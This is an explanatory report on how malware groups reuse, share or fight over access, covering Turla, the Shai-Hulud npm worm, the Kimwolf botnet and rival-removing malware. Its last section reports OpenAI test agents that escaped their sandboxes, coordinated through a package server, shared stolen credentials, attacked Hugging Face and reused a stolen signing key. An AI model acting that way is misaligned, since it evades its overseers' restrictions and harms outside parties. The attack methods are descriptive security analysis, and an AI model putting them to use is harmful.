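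An active server gives access to current victims, and its operators keep adding more. But Storm-0156 chose the victims, so they were not always the ones Turla would have wanted. If Storm-0156 was careless and a defender noticed its malware, the investigation could expose Turla too. An attacker also has to break into an active server, but can buy an expired domain.

Turla's dealings with Gamaredon, another Russian group, look different. In February 2025 a Gamaredon tool on a Ukrainian computer restarted Turla's backdoor, Kazuar. In April and June, Gamaredon's tools installed a version of Kazuar on three machines. ESET's *Gamaredon X Turla collab* reports that Turla appeared on only seven Ukrainian machines in 18 months, while Gamaredon had broken into hundreds or thousands. Turla apparently wanted only the most valuable machines.

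Turla could also have caused the same events by secretly taking over Gamaredon's infrastructure. One of Gamaredon's tools contained a token that let anyone who had it edit the web page from which the tool received commands. ESET thinks a takeover is unlikely because Turla would have had to reproduce Gamaredon's whole sequence of tools. It considers Gamaredon very likely to have provided the access, since both groups belong to the FSB, and that would make this a partnership. Some doubt remains because Turla has taken over other groups' servers before.

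### Shai-Hulud publishes its victims' secrets

A stolen password or access token works for anyone who has it until it expires or someone cancels it, even if there is no malware on the victim's machine. Thieves normally keep such secrets to themselves or sell them, but the Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 put many on public web pages.

The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages that programmers build into their own software. Installing an infected package ran the worm, which searched the machine for passwords, tokens and keys. If it found an npm publishing token, it added itself to every package the token could change, and so reached the people who installed those packages.

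The first wave of the Shai-Hulud worm began on September 15, 2025, with the package @ctrl/tinycolor and 150 others, according to *Shai-Hulud*, an analysis by GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets. The worm made victims' private code public. The initial phase ended the next afternoon, but new victims started appearing four hours later. Security Boulevard's copy of the analysis, *Shai-Hulud* (2025), reports that most of the leaked secrets soon stopped working. Of these, 139 were temporary tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and expired automatically when the job using them finished. Another 37 secrets, mainly GitHub tokens, still worked when GitGuardian wrote its analysis.

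A larger wave followed on November 24. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages, with more than 20 million weekly downloads in total. This time the worm used stolen GitHub accounts to post its victims' secrets in new public repositories (project folders). GitGuardian examined one set of these repositories, and IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* gives estimates for a larger set.

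| November 2025 wave | GitGuardian | IBTimes UK |
|---|---|---|
| Public repositories | 20,649 | About 30,000 |
| Secrets found | 33,185, after removing duplicates and false matches | About 400,000, unfiltered |
| Still valid when tested | 3,760 | About 10,000 |

The raw total overstates the leak because the worm's scanner mistook a lot of harmless text for passwords, including some from the worm's own files, and because the same secrets appeared in many repositories. GitGuardian found that about one secret in nine was valid when tested. More had probably worked when they leaked, since some owners had canceled theirs before the test.

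The cloud security company Wiz found that more than 60 percent of the leaked npm tokens still worked on December 1, a week after the outbreak. These tokens were the most useful to another worm, because anyone who copied one could publish an infected package.

### Did one leak feed the next?

In the November wave, if a victim had no GitHub token, the worm searched GitHub for a repository it had created with an earlier victim's account. It took a token from that repository and used it to publish the new victim's secrets. One victim's leak thus helped the worm expose another victim, though both infections belonged to the same campaign.

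The November worm also installed a backdoor that took commands from discussion pages on GitHub. A design flaw allowed text posted there to run on the victim's machine. By November 27 GitGuardian had seen no real attempt to use the backdoor, but a few people, probably unconnected with the attackers, had opened discussions on affected repositories. GitHub was deleting those repositories, which should have prevented anyone from using the backdoor for long.

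The evidence is weaker for links between campaigns. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud* connects the September wave with s1ngularity, a recent attack on a package called Nx in which thieves took GitHub tokens. If those tokens were used to get into the first accounts compromised in Shai-Hulud, one leak did lead to the next. But Wiz based the connection on who the victims were, and organizations that are careless with tokens could have been hit twice for unrelated reasons. The same people may also have carried out both attacks, using tokens they had stolen themselves.

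The 37 secrets still valid in September could have helped someone start the November wave, but their validity doesn't show that anyone used them. A record that someone used a particular leaked token to publish the first infected package would be much better evidence. GitGuardian believed that the November attackers were the same ones as before, who would have had their own copies of whatever they stole.

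By 2026 a variant of the worm called Mini Shai-Hulud was spreading, and its source code was public, so other people could run it too. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes two waves in May to a group called TeamPCP but cautions that any competent attacker could now copy the method. One of those waves began with a technique that required no stolen credential, so canceling every token from the earlier leaks would not have prevented it.

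## The Kimwolf botnet and residential proxy networks

In late 2025 a botnet called Kimwolf infected around two million devices, most of them cheap Android TV boxes. Many already contained software that let a residential proxy company sell the use of their internet connections. The company's service was meant to route customers' traffic through people's homes to the internet, but Kimwolf's operators used it to send malware into the home networks.

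### How a TV box becomes a proxy

A residential proxy network routes customers' traffic through other people's home devices. The traffic reaches websites from a household's internet address, often in a city the customer has chosen. Criminals use such networks to get around blocklists, limits on login attempts and bans on visitors from certain countries. Lumen, an American telecommunications company, has also seen AI companies use them to collect training data from websites.

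The provider needs software running in millions of homes. Some people install it knowingly in return for a small payment, but most don't know they have it. Uren (2026) explains in *Google's Cyber Disruption Unit Kicks Its First Goal* that IPIDEA, a Chinese provider that was probably the largest in the world, paid developers to put its software into their apps.

Many TV boxes come with proxy software already installed. Journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security (2026), describes no-name boxes sold for $40 to $400 with the promise of free access to subscription video. The security startup Synthient bought several of the models it had seen most often in Kimwolf and found them already running a malicious proxy program (*A Broken System Fueling Botnets*).

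### From the proxy into the home

A home router normally stops outsiders from opening connections to the devices behind it. This protected many TV boxes that had almost no security of their own. Their makers had left enabled a factory maintenance feature that accepts commands without a password from anyone who can reach it.

Residential proxy software runs on a device behind the home router. When a customer requests a website, the software sends the request out to the internet. A request for an address on the home network may instead go to another device there, or to the device running the proxy. Providers tried to block requests for internal addresses, but some of their filters were incomplete, and Kimwolf's operators found a way around them.

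A household could be exposed without owning a proxy device. Krebs on Security gives the example of a guest whose phone has a game that contains hidden proxy software. Once the phone joins the home's Wi-Fi, an attacker can rent that connection and search the network for vulnerable devices. By the time the guest leaves, the host's TV box and digital photo frame may both be infected with Kimwolf.

Researchers at the University of Sherbrooke in Canada had already warned by 2022 that customers of an earlier proxy service, 911S5, could explore the local networks of infected machines.

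### Kimwolf's growth through IPIDEA

Benjamin Brundage, Synthient's founder, began tracking Kimwolf closely in October 2025. By early December he had found a one-to-one overlap between new Kimwolf infections and IP addresses that IPIDEA was renting out. On December 1, Synthient's decoy machines also recorded Kimwolf's commands arriving through IPIDEA's network, which is more direct evidence than the overlap that Kimwolf used this route.

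Synthient found that 67 percent of the Android devices in IPIDEA's pool accepted commands without a password, and its scans identified about 6 million vulnerable addresses. Kimwolf usually infected a device within minutes after it joined the pool.

Krebs on Security reports that after one attempt to shut down its control servers, Kimwolf grew from almost nothing to two million infected systems in a couple of days, just by going through IPIDEA. Few botnets could recover so fast if they had to find new victims by themselves.

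On December 17 Brundage warned 11 proxy providers, all of which were vulnerable to some degree. IPIDEA fixed its vulnerability on December 28. Another provider, Oxylabs, also changed its filters but said it had found no sign that Kimwolf had used its network. Synthient could not identify all the providers Kimwolf had targeted, though IPIDEA was the main one.

### How many devices did it infect?

Researchers can count internet addresses more easily than infected TV boxes. A home's public address can change, so the same box may appear under several. XLab, a Chinese security company, saw 2.7 million addresses in total but estimated that Kimwolf had infected at least 1.8 million devices. Synthient saw about 12 million addresses a week and estimated more than 2 million devices, or roughly six addresses per device.

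Counts of addresses can also be too low, because two infected boxes in one home share an address and some owners switch their boxes off at night or when away. Synthient tracked Kimwolf partly through the services that sold access to its devices. It also received a screenshot of the operators' own dashboard from early November, which showed a distribution across countries similar to the one Synthient had found. The screenshot supports Synthient's estimate of where the infections were more than its estimate of how many there were, because the botnet grew a great deal over the next two months.

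Lumen estimated that Kimwolf had about 800,000 devices in mid-October, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. Growth to around two million by the end of the year is therefore plausible, but the estimates are too rough to show whether XLab's or Synthient's is more accurate.

### The link to Aisuru

Kimwolf grew out of Aisuru, a botnet of routers, cameras and similar devices that appeared in 2024. Krebs on Security reports that someone used Aisuru in October 2025 to give Kimwolf its first machines.

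Researchers have disagreed about whether the same people ran Kimwolf and Aisuru. In January 2026 Krebs on Security reported that a different group probably operated Aisuru, and cited XLab's work. But XLab had found shared code and infrastructure and attributed both botnets to one group, according to TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices*. Lumen's researchers told CyberScoop that some of the same criminals ran both. In August 2026 Unit 42 described them as two sets of code run by the same operators, Aisuru for Linux devices and Kimwolf for Android.

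Most of the evidence now suggests that Aisuru and Kimwolf shared at least some operators. If so, Aisuru's role in starting Kimwolf was a case of one group moving to a better botnet, and the only outside help came from the proxy networks.

### What the operators did with it

Kimwolf's operators made money in three ways, according to Synthient:

- They rented out the botnet for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops responding.
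- They sold the infected devices' bandwidth as residential proxies, for as little as $1,400 a month for unlimited use.
- They installed other companies' software on the devices, apparently for payment, much as a pay-per-install service does.

One of the programs they installed was Byteconnect, proxy software from Plainproxies. When Synthient connected to Byteconnect's network, it saw a flood of attempts to log in to email servers and popular websites with stolen passwords. Several large proxy providers also mixed Kimwolf's devices into their own pools, so a proxy company could end up selling access to a TV box that a rival had enrolled.

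SecurityWeek's *‘Kimwolf’ Android Botnet Ensnares 1.8 Million Devices* reports that XLab found Kimwolf mainly relayed traffic, but that XLab also recorded more than 1.7 billion attack commands. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts the number at just over 25,000. The two figures almost certainly count different things. XLab may have counted a command once for every device that received it, while prosecutors counted each command only once.

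### Google's action against IPIDEA

In late January 2026 Google used court orders to take down dozens of the web domains that IPIDEA used to control devices and market its services. It also identified more than 600 Android apps and 3,000 Windows programs that appeared to connect to IPIDEA, and shared technical details with other companies and the police. The Wall Street Journal reported that the action would remove more than nine million Android devices from the network.

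Google's threat intelligence group had seen more than 550 of the groups it tracks use IPIDEA's addresses in a single week that month, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. The figure shows how many groups hid behind home connections, but it doesn't show how many broke into the home networks, as Kimwolf did. Some of the groups may not have been IPIDEA's direct customers, because providers resell one another's devices.

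IPIDEA was running again within hours. Lumen estimates that IPIDEA's traffic fell by about a third and its number of infected devices by a quarter, and that both stayed down for months. By early July, it was larger than before Google's action, with close to ten million addresses a day.

Resale between competitors probably helped it recover. At least four large proxy services had connections to IPIDEA, which gave it access to devices it had not enrolled. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports more generally that operators who lose part of their own botnet start buying capacity from their competitors.

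Dependence on IPIDEA hurt some of those competitors. Popa, the botnet behind the provider NetNut, shrank by about 15 percent when Google disrupted IPIDEA and never fully recovered. Another botnet, Jaguar, lost many devices between February and May, probably because the disruption had interrupted the spread of its malware. The provider Kookeey lost no devices.

On July 2, Google and the FBI took action against NetNut, which Google estimated had at least 2 million devices. That month, Lumen still counted nearly 20 million addresses a day across more than 30 malicious proxy botnets. Google's actions disrupted particular companies, but customers could still easily find a proxy.

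### Kimwolf after the opening closed

The repair at IPIDEA was the closest thing to a test of how much Kimwolf needed the proxy networks. Krebs on Security reports that Synthient's public disclosure on January 2, five days after the repair, slowed Kimwolf's spread "somewhat". The effect might have been larger, but other proxy services may still have let attackers through. Lumen was also blocking Kimwolf's control servers at the time. Over four months, it blocked more than 550 control servers belonging to Kimwolf and Aisuru.

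The disclosure also helped other criminals learn the method. Several new botnets copied it and competed with Kimwolf for the same devices. One of them, JackSkid, searched home networks in the same way. Google notes that attackers have also used NetNut to infect devices with variants of the older botnet Mirai.

Kimwolf's operators had meanwhile prepared for further takedowns. On February 3, Unit 42 found a new version that looked up its control servers through public records on the Ethereum blockchain, which no domain company can delete. It used an address on the anonymity network Tor as a backup. The new version also left the search for victims to separate loaders instead of doing it itself, a division of labor common among other criminal gangs.

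On March 19 American authorities seized control servers and domains belonging to Kimwolf, Aisuru, JackSkid and a fourth botnet, Mossad, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the alleged operators. Together the four botnets had infected more than 3 million devices. *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reports an arrest in May and describes Kimwolf as reborn. But the new version it describes dates from before the seizure, so it shows that the operators had prepared for a takedown, not that the botnet survived this one. Unit 42's August report gives no estimate of Kimwolf's size after March.

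### Did IPIDEA supply Kimwolf?

Kimwolf's use of IPIDEA falls between market supply and uncoordinated reuse. IPIDEA sold anyone the use of a home's connection to reach other websites, but it did not offer control of the devices in the home. Its security officer told Brundage that the service was designed to block access to those devices and that an old testing module had failed to do so. Spur, a company that identifies proxy traffic, tested the service and found that IPIDEA and all its resellers allowed full access to home networks, so Kimwolf's operators didn't need inside help.

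Google holds IPIDEA more responsible than Synthient does. Google said in a statement quoted in Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026) that IPIDEA's software "played a key role in adding devices to the botnets", including Aisuru and Kimwolf. Synthient wrote that IPIDEA had no involvement with Kimwolf's operators, who had named one of their programs to make it look like IPIDEA's. Both accounts can be right, since IPIDEA's software could have been essential to Kimwolf without anyone at the company agreeing to help.

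Kimwolf's operators may still have had a business connection with IPIDEA. Krebs on Security reported in October 2025 that Aisuru's operators appeared to be installing IPIDEA's software on infected devices. IPIDEA denied any link, and Krebs later accepted that the denial might be true. If the original report was correct and the same people ran Kimwolf, they were supplying IPIDEA with devices while also using its network to take over others.

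IPIDEA had little to gain and much to lose from Kimwolf getting into its devices. Emotet's operators could earn money when TrickBot took over a machine, but Kimwolf's operators took over IPIDEA's devices and sold the same bandwidth themselves. Kimwolf's attacks could also get those homes' IP addresses onto blocklists, which makes them less useful as proxies. For example, Lumen found a credit card thief whose software automatically discarded proxies with bad reputations. Kimwolf also drew attention to IPIDEA, although Google might have acted anyway, since it had already sued over BadBox 2.0, another botnet linked to the company.

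These losses gave IPIDEA a reason to keep Kimwolf out, whereas the author of an abandoned worm has no reason to close its backdoors. IPIDEA fixed the problem 11 days after Brundage's warning, but attackers had already been exploiting it for months.

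## Malware that removes or locks out its rivals

Botnets that copied Kimwolf's method soon competed with it for TV boxes, and rivalry like this is common. Many malware families search a newly infected machine for other malware and delete it. Some also block the route they used to get in, so that other attackers can't use it.

### Why infections get in each other's way

The simplest reason to remove rival malware is to free up processor time for a cryptocurrency miner, a program that earns digital coins by doing calculations. Fuentes, Hilt and colleagues, in *A Floating Battleground*, ran XMRig, the miner that criminals usually install on cloud servers, on a server of their own. Processor use rose from an average of 13 percent to 100 percent, and the server's website became slow or unusable. At that rate, the monthly bill would have risen from about $20 to $130. A second miner would have had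 to share the processor with the first, because there was no spare capacity.

Bandwidth is limited in the same way for botnets that flood websites or sell proxy connections. Any number of thieves can have the password to the same bank account, but they compete for the money because only one of them can take it.

An infection that is easy to notice can also get a hidden one removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that owners take 60 days on average to notice a hidden proxy program but only 10 days to notice a miner that slows everything down. A proxy seller who earns 10 cents a day from the machine makes $6 if his program is the only infection, but $1 if a miner is there too and the owner wipes everything after noticing it. Deleting the miner is therefore worth up to $5 to him. A thief who copied all the passwords on the first day loses much less when the owner cleans up.

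### Feuds from 2003 to 2010

Welchia appeared in August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm, and entered Windows machines through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw and restarted the machine. The fix shut out Blaster and any other malware that relied on that flaw. No reliable count exists of the machines Welchia repaired. Its search for new machines to infect flooded some company networks with traffic. The worm's author had no obvious way to profit from it.

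In 2004, Deadhat entered machines through Mydoom's open backdoor, removed Mydoom, and left only its own key-protected update channel. If Deadhat removed Mydoom completely, the machine became less useful to later intruders. How often the removal was complete is unknown.

That spring, the people who wrote three email worms, Netsky, Bagle and Mydoom, insulted one another in messages hidden in their code. Versions of Netsky removed Bagle and Mydoom, and some versions of Bagle removed Netsky. None of the worms could prevent a rival from infecting a computer again, because people kept opening infected attachments. All three stayed widespread, and dozens of new versions appeared within a few months. Sven Jaschan, the German teenager who wrote Netsky, also wrote Sasser.

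SpyEye, a kit for stealing from bank accounts, came with an option to remove Zeus, then the leading kit. Removing Zeus could keep a victim's bank logins from a competitor, but it did not fix the weakness that had let Zeus in. No public data show how often the option worked. The rivalry ended in late 2010, when Zeus's developer left the business and gave his source code to SpyEye's developer.

### Mirai and its descendants

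Mirai took over routers, cameras and other devices in 2016 by trying common passwords on telnet, an old remote-login service. It then shut down telnet on each device to keep others out. Mirai runs only in memory, so a restart removes it and turns telnet back on.

Someone published Mirai's source code that autumn, and many people built botnets from it. Within weeks, Dale Drew, security chief of the network company Level 3, described a "turf war" over devices, according to IBTimes UK's *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war*.

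The best measurement of that war is in Griffioen's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022), which includes a study he did with Doerr. In early 2018 they ran 7,500 decoy devices for six weeks and recorded 300 million login attempts from 203,920 addresses. They also monitored about 65,000 unused internet addresses for scanning. Most variants included their own name in their login attempts, which showed the researchers which variant controlled the attacking device. A flaw in Mirai's random number generator let them calculate when each infection had started.

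The study identified 39 variants. Of all new infections, 88.5 percent were on devices that had been infected before. Often the same botnet was regaining a device it had lost when the device restarted. About 175,000 devices had only one variant during the study, while 28,000 (14 percent) switched from one variant to another at least once.

After a restart, it took a day and nine hours on average for a device to be infected again, but only an hour and a half when the same variant returned. Infected devices send working passwords back to the operator, who can reuse them. Griffioen suspects that operators also watch for devices that drop offline, but couldn't confirm this from outside. Bigger botnets were generally quicker to take over devices that others had lost.

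The lock-out also had a gap, because Mirai looked for telnet on two network ports but closed only the usual one. Most of its descendants inherited the mistake. As a result, 8.9 percent of infected devices had more than one variant at once. The researchers could tell these apart from two devices sharing a home's address because both infections stopped at the same moment, when the device restarted. The variant MIORI was present on 5,680 devices with multiple infections and JOSHO on 3,726. The researchers found no rivals on devices running MASUTA or SORA, whose developers seem to have corrected the mistake.

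Some variants also lost devices by crashing them. In one network, devices with MASUTA restarted after 32 minutes on average and those with MIORI after 106 minutes, while Hajime, another botnet built on Mirai's code, lasted far longer. Differences that large suggest that the malware caused many of the crashes, and each crash gave rival malware another chance to infect the device.

### Botnets that seldom met

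Mirai's descendants competed for devices that all of them could enter. Hajime and a later descendant, Mozi, each added other ways in. Hajime used 10 and Mozi 15, with only four in common. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues tracked both from July 2022 to February 2023 in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023). On an average day, Hajime had roughly 14,000 infected devices and Mozi roughly 17,000.

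Each botnet used around 900,000 internet addresses over the eight months, but only 16,221 addresses had infections from both. If an address switched from one botnet to the other and back, the researchers assumed that two devices were sharing it. If it switched only once, and within six hours, they counted a possible takeover. They found 611 of these, though in some cases an internet provider had probably given the address to a different customer.

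The low number of takeovers is better explained by the botnets' different ways of breaking into devices. Among the Hajime addresses for which a scanning service had data, 40 percent appeared to be MikroTik devices, and only Hajime had an attack written specifically for those. Lock-outs could also have kept the number low, since both botnets close the openings they know of, but they are unlikely to be the main reason. Half of Hajime's infections lasted less than six hours, and Hajime cannot survive a restart, so Mozi had many chances to take its devices.

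Böck and colleagues speculate that operators chose different methods to avoid competition. Those choices were old by then, because Hajime had last been updated in 2018 and police had arrested Mozi's operators in 2021.

### Cryptominers on cloud servers

Many Linux miners look for competitors as one of their first steps. Trend Micro's *War of Linux Cryptocurrency Miners* describes samples that stop rival miners, delete their files and prevent them from running again. Trend Micro's *Linux Coin Miner Copied Scripts From KORKERDS* describes a miner that copied code from another miner and removed other malware as well as competing miners. The Pacha Group targeted the Rocke Group in particular. Its malware blocked infected machines from reaching a list of addresses that Rocke's miners needed, according to TechRadar's *Cryptomining gangs go to war over unsecured Linux systems*.

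Code like this shows that its author wanted to remove a rival, but not that the removal worked. Fuentes and colleagues watched two groups, Kinsing and 8220, compete for servers that both broke into through flaws in Oracle's WebLogic software. Control of a server could change several times a day. Then Kinsing began giving its files random names, spreading copies across many folders and deleting its setup files, and 8220's removal script could no longer find Kinsing's malware. 8220 broke into one server seven times within a few days but never lasted longer than 13 minutes.

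This single server doesn't show how often Kinsing won elsewhere, but it does show that removing a rival without locking it out has little lasting effect, because 8220 could keep getting back in. Kinsing still removes rivals. In *An Orchestrated Sandbox for Side-Channel Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems Malware*, a 2025 study of malware on industrial and similar devices, a Kinsing sample downloaded its miner after four and a half minutes and a script for eliminating competitors less than three minutes later.

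Some mining groups rarely removed their rivals' malware. Outlaw carried a removal script but rarely needed it, because it mostly broke in by guessing passwords and so ended up on different servers from its rivals. Kek Security attacked some of the same servers as Kinsing and 8220 but seldom tried to remove their malware. Its own malware could also launch denial-of-service attacks, and Fuentes and colleagues suggest that the group had other priorities.

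### Lock-outs without a miner

Two recent cases are harder to explain by a shortage of processor time. In August 2025, Akamai researcher Yonatan Gilvarg and colleagues found malware that had entered decoy servers through Docker, a system for running programs in separate containers. Server owners sometimes leave Docker's control interface open to the internet. The malware blocked outside access to the interface, and according to SecurityWeek it renewed the block every minute. Unlike an earlier version, it did not install a miner. Akamai thought the attackers might be preparing a botnet, in which case they would want the servers to themselves later.

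In April 2026 researchers at the security company SentinelOne found PCPJack, a worm that began by deleting the tools of TeamPCP, the group linked to some of the Shai-Hulud attacks. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* describes how the worm then stole passwords and access keys for cloud services, email and cryptocurrency accounts. It removed TeamPCP's cryptocurrency miner but didn't install one of its own. Each infected machine reported to the operator whether the worm had replaced TeamPCP, but those results aren't public. SentinelLABS lists no step that closed the openings the worm had used, and TeamPCP could have returned if they stayed open.

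The researchers suspected a former member of TeamPCP but had no firm evidence. A grudge would explain the choice of target. A password thief also has business reasons to want a machine to himself. If the owner notices TeamPCP's miner, he may change every password on the machine. Buyers may also pay more for stolen access that nobody else is selling.

### Does scarcity predict who fights?

Economists call a resource rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. If rivalry were the only factor, criminals would share tools and passwords freely and fight over machines.

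| Resource | Used up? | What criminals did |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and lists of common passwords | No | Mirai's competitors copied both from one another |
| Crypters | Not directly, though heavy use makes them easier to recognize | Many families used the same ones |
| Processor time | Yes | Most miners removed rivals, but Kek Security seldom did |
| Control of routers and cameras | Yes | Mirai variants fought, while Hajime and Mozi rarely met |
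| Stolen passwords | Only when someone spends the money or the owner changes them | Shai-Hulud published them, but SpyEye and PCPJack removed competing thieves |
| Access to a company's network | Partly | Emotet's operators sold it to TrickBot's |

The evidence on tools fits the prediction well. Even competitors copied Mirai's passwords, and smaller botnets mostly copied from larger ones. But copying a password doesn't increase the number of devices it opens. MASUTA's operators added the default password of an old video recorder and gained 2,645 devices in Vietnam in one day, more than quadrupling the botnet there. A competitor who had copied the password first would have taken some of those devices.

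Scarcity alone doesn't reliably predict whether malware groups will fight over machines. Two groups have to reach the same machine before they can fight over it, and Hajime and Mozi seldom did. Payment also affects whether groups share. Pay-per-install services put several customers' programs on one machine because each customer paid, and Emotet's operators let TrickBot in for the same reason. 8220 offered Kinsing nothing in return for sharing a machine's processor.

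Criminals also sometimes benefit from the rivals they remove. Fuentes and colleagues found signs that TeamTNT, another mining group, originally looked for servers that Kinsing had already broken into. If so, Kinsing had found TeamTNT's victims for it, as Mydoom had for Deadhat. TeamTNT left notes on some of its victims' machines offering a free cleanup.

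## OpenAI's test agents and the shared package server, May to July 2026

In the cases described so far, people wrote the malware and decided how it would treat other malware. In 2026, AI agents helped one another break into computers without anyone telling them to. An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own by running programs and using other tools. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing large numbers of agents that it meant to keep apart, but they found one another through a server they all used to download software. In July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets.

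These agents were rogue AI systems in the sense used here, since OpenAI had tried to confine them and did not want them to attack anyone. But they all came from one company, so they were more like colleagues than rival gangs.

### From a stray file to a message board

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Many sandboxes had no internet access, but the agents often needed extra software for their tasks. So OpenAI used a product called Artifactory to run a package server, which stores software for other machines to download. OpenAI gave the agents a shared login, which also let them save files on the server, where other agents could read them.

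OpenAI's technical report on the incident begins on May 8, when an agent in training had a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to get onto the internet through the package server, but the attempt left a file on the server. The report's timeline also lists an earlier file, from April 20, but doesn't explain its purpose.

On May 12 another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't download. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it saved a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes reasoning in which the agent doubted the note would work. OpenAI does not report that anyone supplied the file.

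From May 13, other agents exploring the server found notes like this one and began adding their own. The notes gradually became a message board. The agents could use it with the shared login, so they didn't have to break into anything.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the May 12 agent had seen the stray file left on May 8, or that the file helped anyone. But agents left the notes for other agents to find, so the purely accidental stage was short.

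The board soon helped agents get around OpenAI's restrictions. By May 26 some had reached the internet through the package server, partly by using information from other agents. In late June agents gained administrator access to the server and used the board to share commands, results and credentials.

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this. In late May an internal team noticed one agent using the board and some agents getting onto the internet without permission. On June 27 security staff traced suspicious network activity to agents using the package server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents' heavy use of the server crashed it. OpenAI then blocked the route to administrator access, withdrew the shared login and rebuilt the server, which erased the board. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not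 yet understand how significant the board was.

### The board comes back

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7 and launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible.

OpenAI asked two research organizations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how one agent started the new board. The agent could see from the server's records that others were downloading packages at the same time. After deciding that its task was impossible, it realized that it could create folders on the server and use their names as messages. Late on July 8 it asked for ideas,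 and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The founder didn't know that other agents had set up a smaller board in a different part of the server about five hours earlier. That two groups invented much the same thing on the same day suggests that erasing the old messages had not removed the cause. OpenAI notes that the model behind these agents had gone through training while the first board existed. The agents may therefore have learned during training to look for one another and kept that habit after the messages were erased.

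The traces of other agents' downloads were an accidental form of help. Nobody left them as a message, but they told the founder that there was someone to ask. After that, the help was almost all deliberate. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. METR sorted most of them by type:

| Type | Number, July 7 to 13 |
|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
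| Questions or requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

Most of the agents in the test never used the board. Those with the hardest tasks had the most reason to use it, and the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed there. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part if they could spend longer on a task.

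The founder gave its notes to a newer agent that had the same task but was allowed more computing time. The newer agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents that took on this work passed parts of it to others.

Agents also worked on problems unrelated to their own tasks. Some ran risky experiments for the group even though a mistake could make them fail. METR found only a few explicit trades of help for help, and saw no sign of agents taking advantage of others' work without contributing. Many of these agents seemed willing to help whoever asked, whereas gangs such as Emotet's and TrickBot's needed a business reason to cooperate.

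### The 14 credentials and the attack on Hugging Face

On July 9 the board's founder found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might be useful, and asked whether anyone had a login. The next day another agent took up the search and found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset. It checked that they gave permission to change things on the site and posted them on the board. METR mentions only two working credentials at this point, while OpenAI counts 14. The credentials worked for anyone who had them, like the secrets that the Shai-Hulud worm published, so the other agents didn't need to find their own.

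Early on July 11 the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal internal data. A second agent confirmed that the method worked and posted it. Hundreds of others then stopped what they were doing and joined in. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board in this period took part in the attack. Agents that joined the board later often began attacking almost immediately.

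On July 9 an agent broke into a testing system that someone was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and announced this on the board. Other agents used the system to reach the internet more easily and later to attack Hugging Face.

By July 13, agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of its source code. They had also stolen more credentials, which they posted for one another. One agent that ran on a different OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset, so it didn't have to steal one itself.

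Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system before knowing whose it was. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer and realized only on July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

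The investigators used AI tools to examine why 100 of the agents had joined the attack. An agent could have more than one reason. Almost all hoped to find something that would help with the test, 25 joined because another agent had assigned them the work, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. METR says it did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Agents often recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

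Agents found it harder to cooperate when they needed the same machines. One agent complained on the board that another's programs were still running on many of Hugging Face's servers and blocking its own work, and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause. Cloud mining gangs fought over processor time for a similar reason.

Most of the agents taking part in the attack stopped running at the same moment early on July 12. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

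### The keys left behind

The closest thing to uncoordinated reuse came six days later. On July 13, agents had broken into the rebuilt package server and stolen a signing key, a secret the server uses to recognize genuine logins. Anyone with the key could create a login with administrator powers.

On July 19, in a separate test run, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left on the server. The means to decrypt it and the code for making new logins were there too, in an area readable without a password. The new agents used them to become administrators again, and from there reached other parts of OpenAI's cloud systems.

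The stolen key still worked because OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft. Replacing it after July 13 would have made the leftover material useless.

In some ways this resembles Turla's use of Andromeda's expired domains. The later agents used key material that earlier agents had left, and OpenAI reports no contact between the two groups. But it is unclear whether the earlier agents left it by accident. They had been sharing files and tools through the server for days, so they could have stored the key material there for any agent that might need it. OpenAI doesn't say whether it came with a message or instructions.

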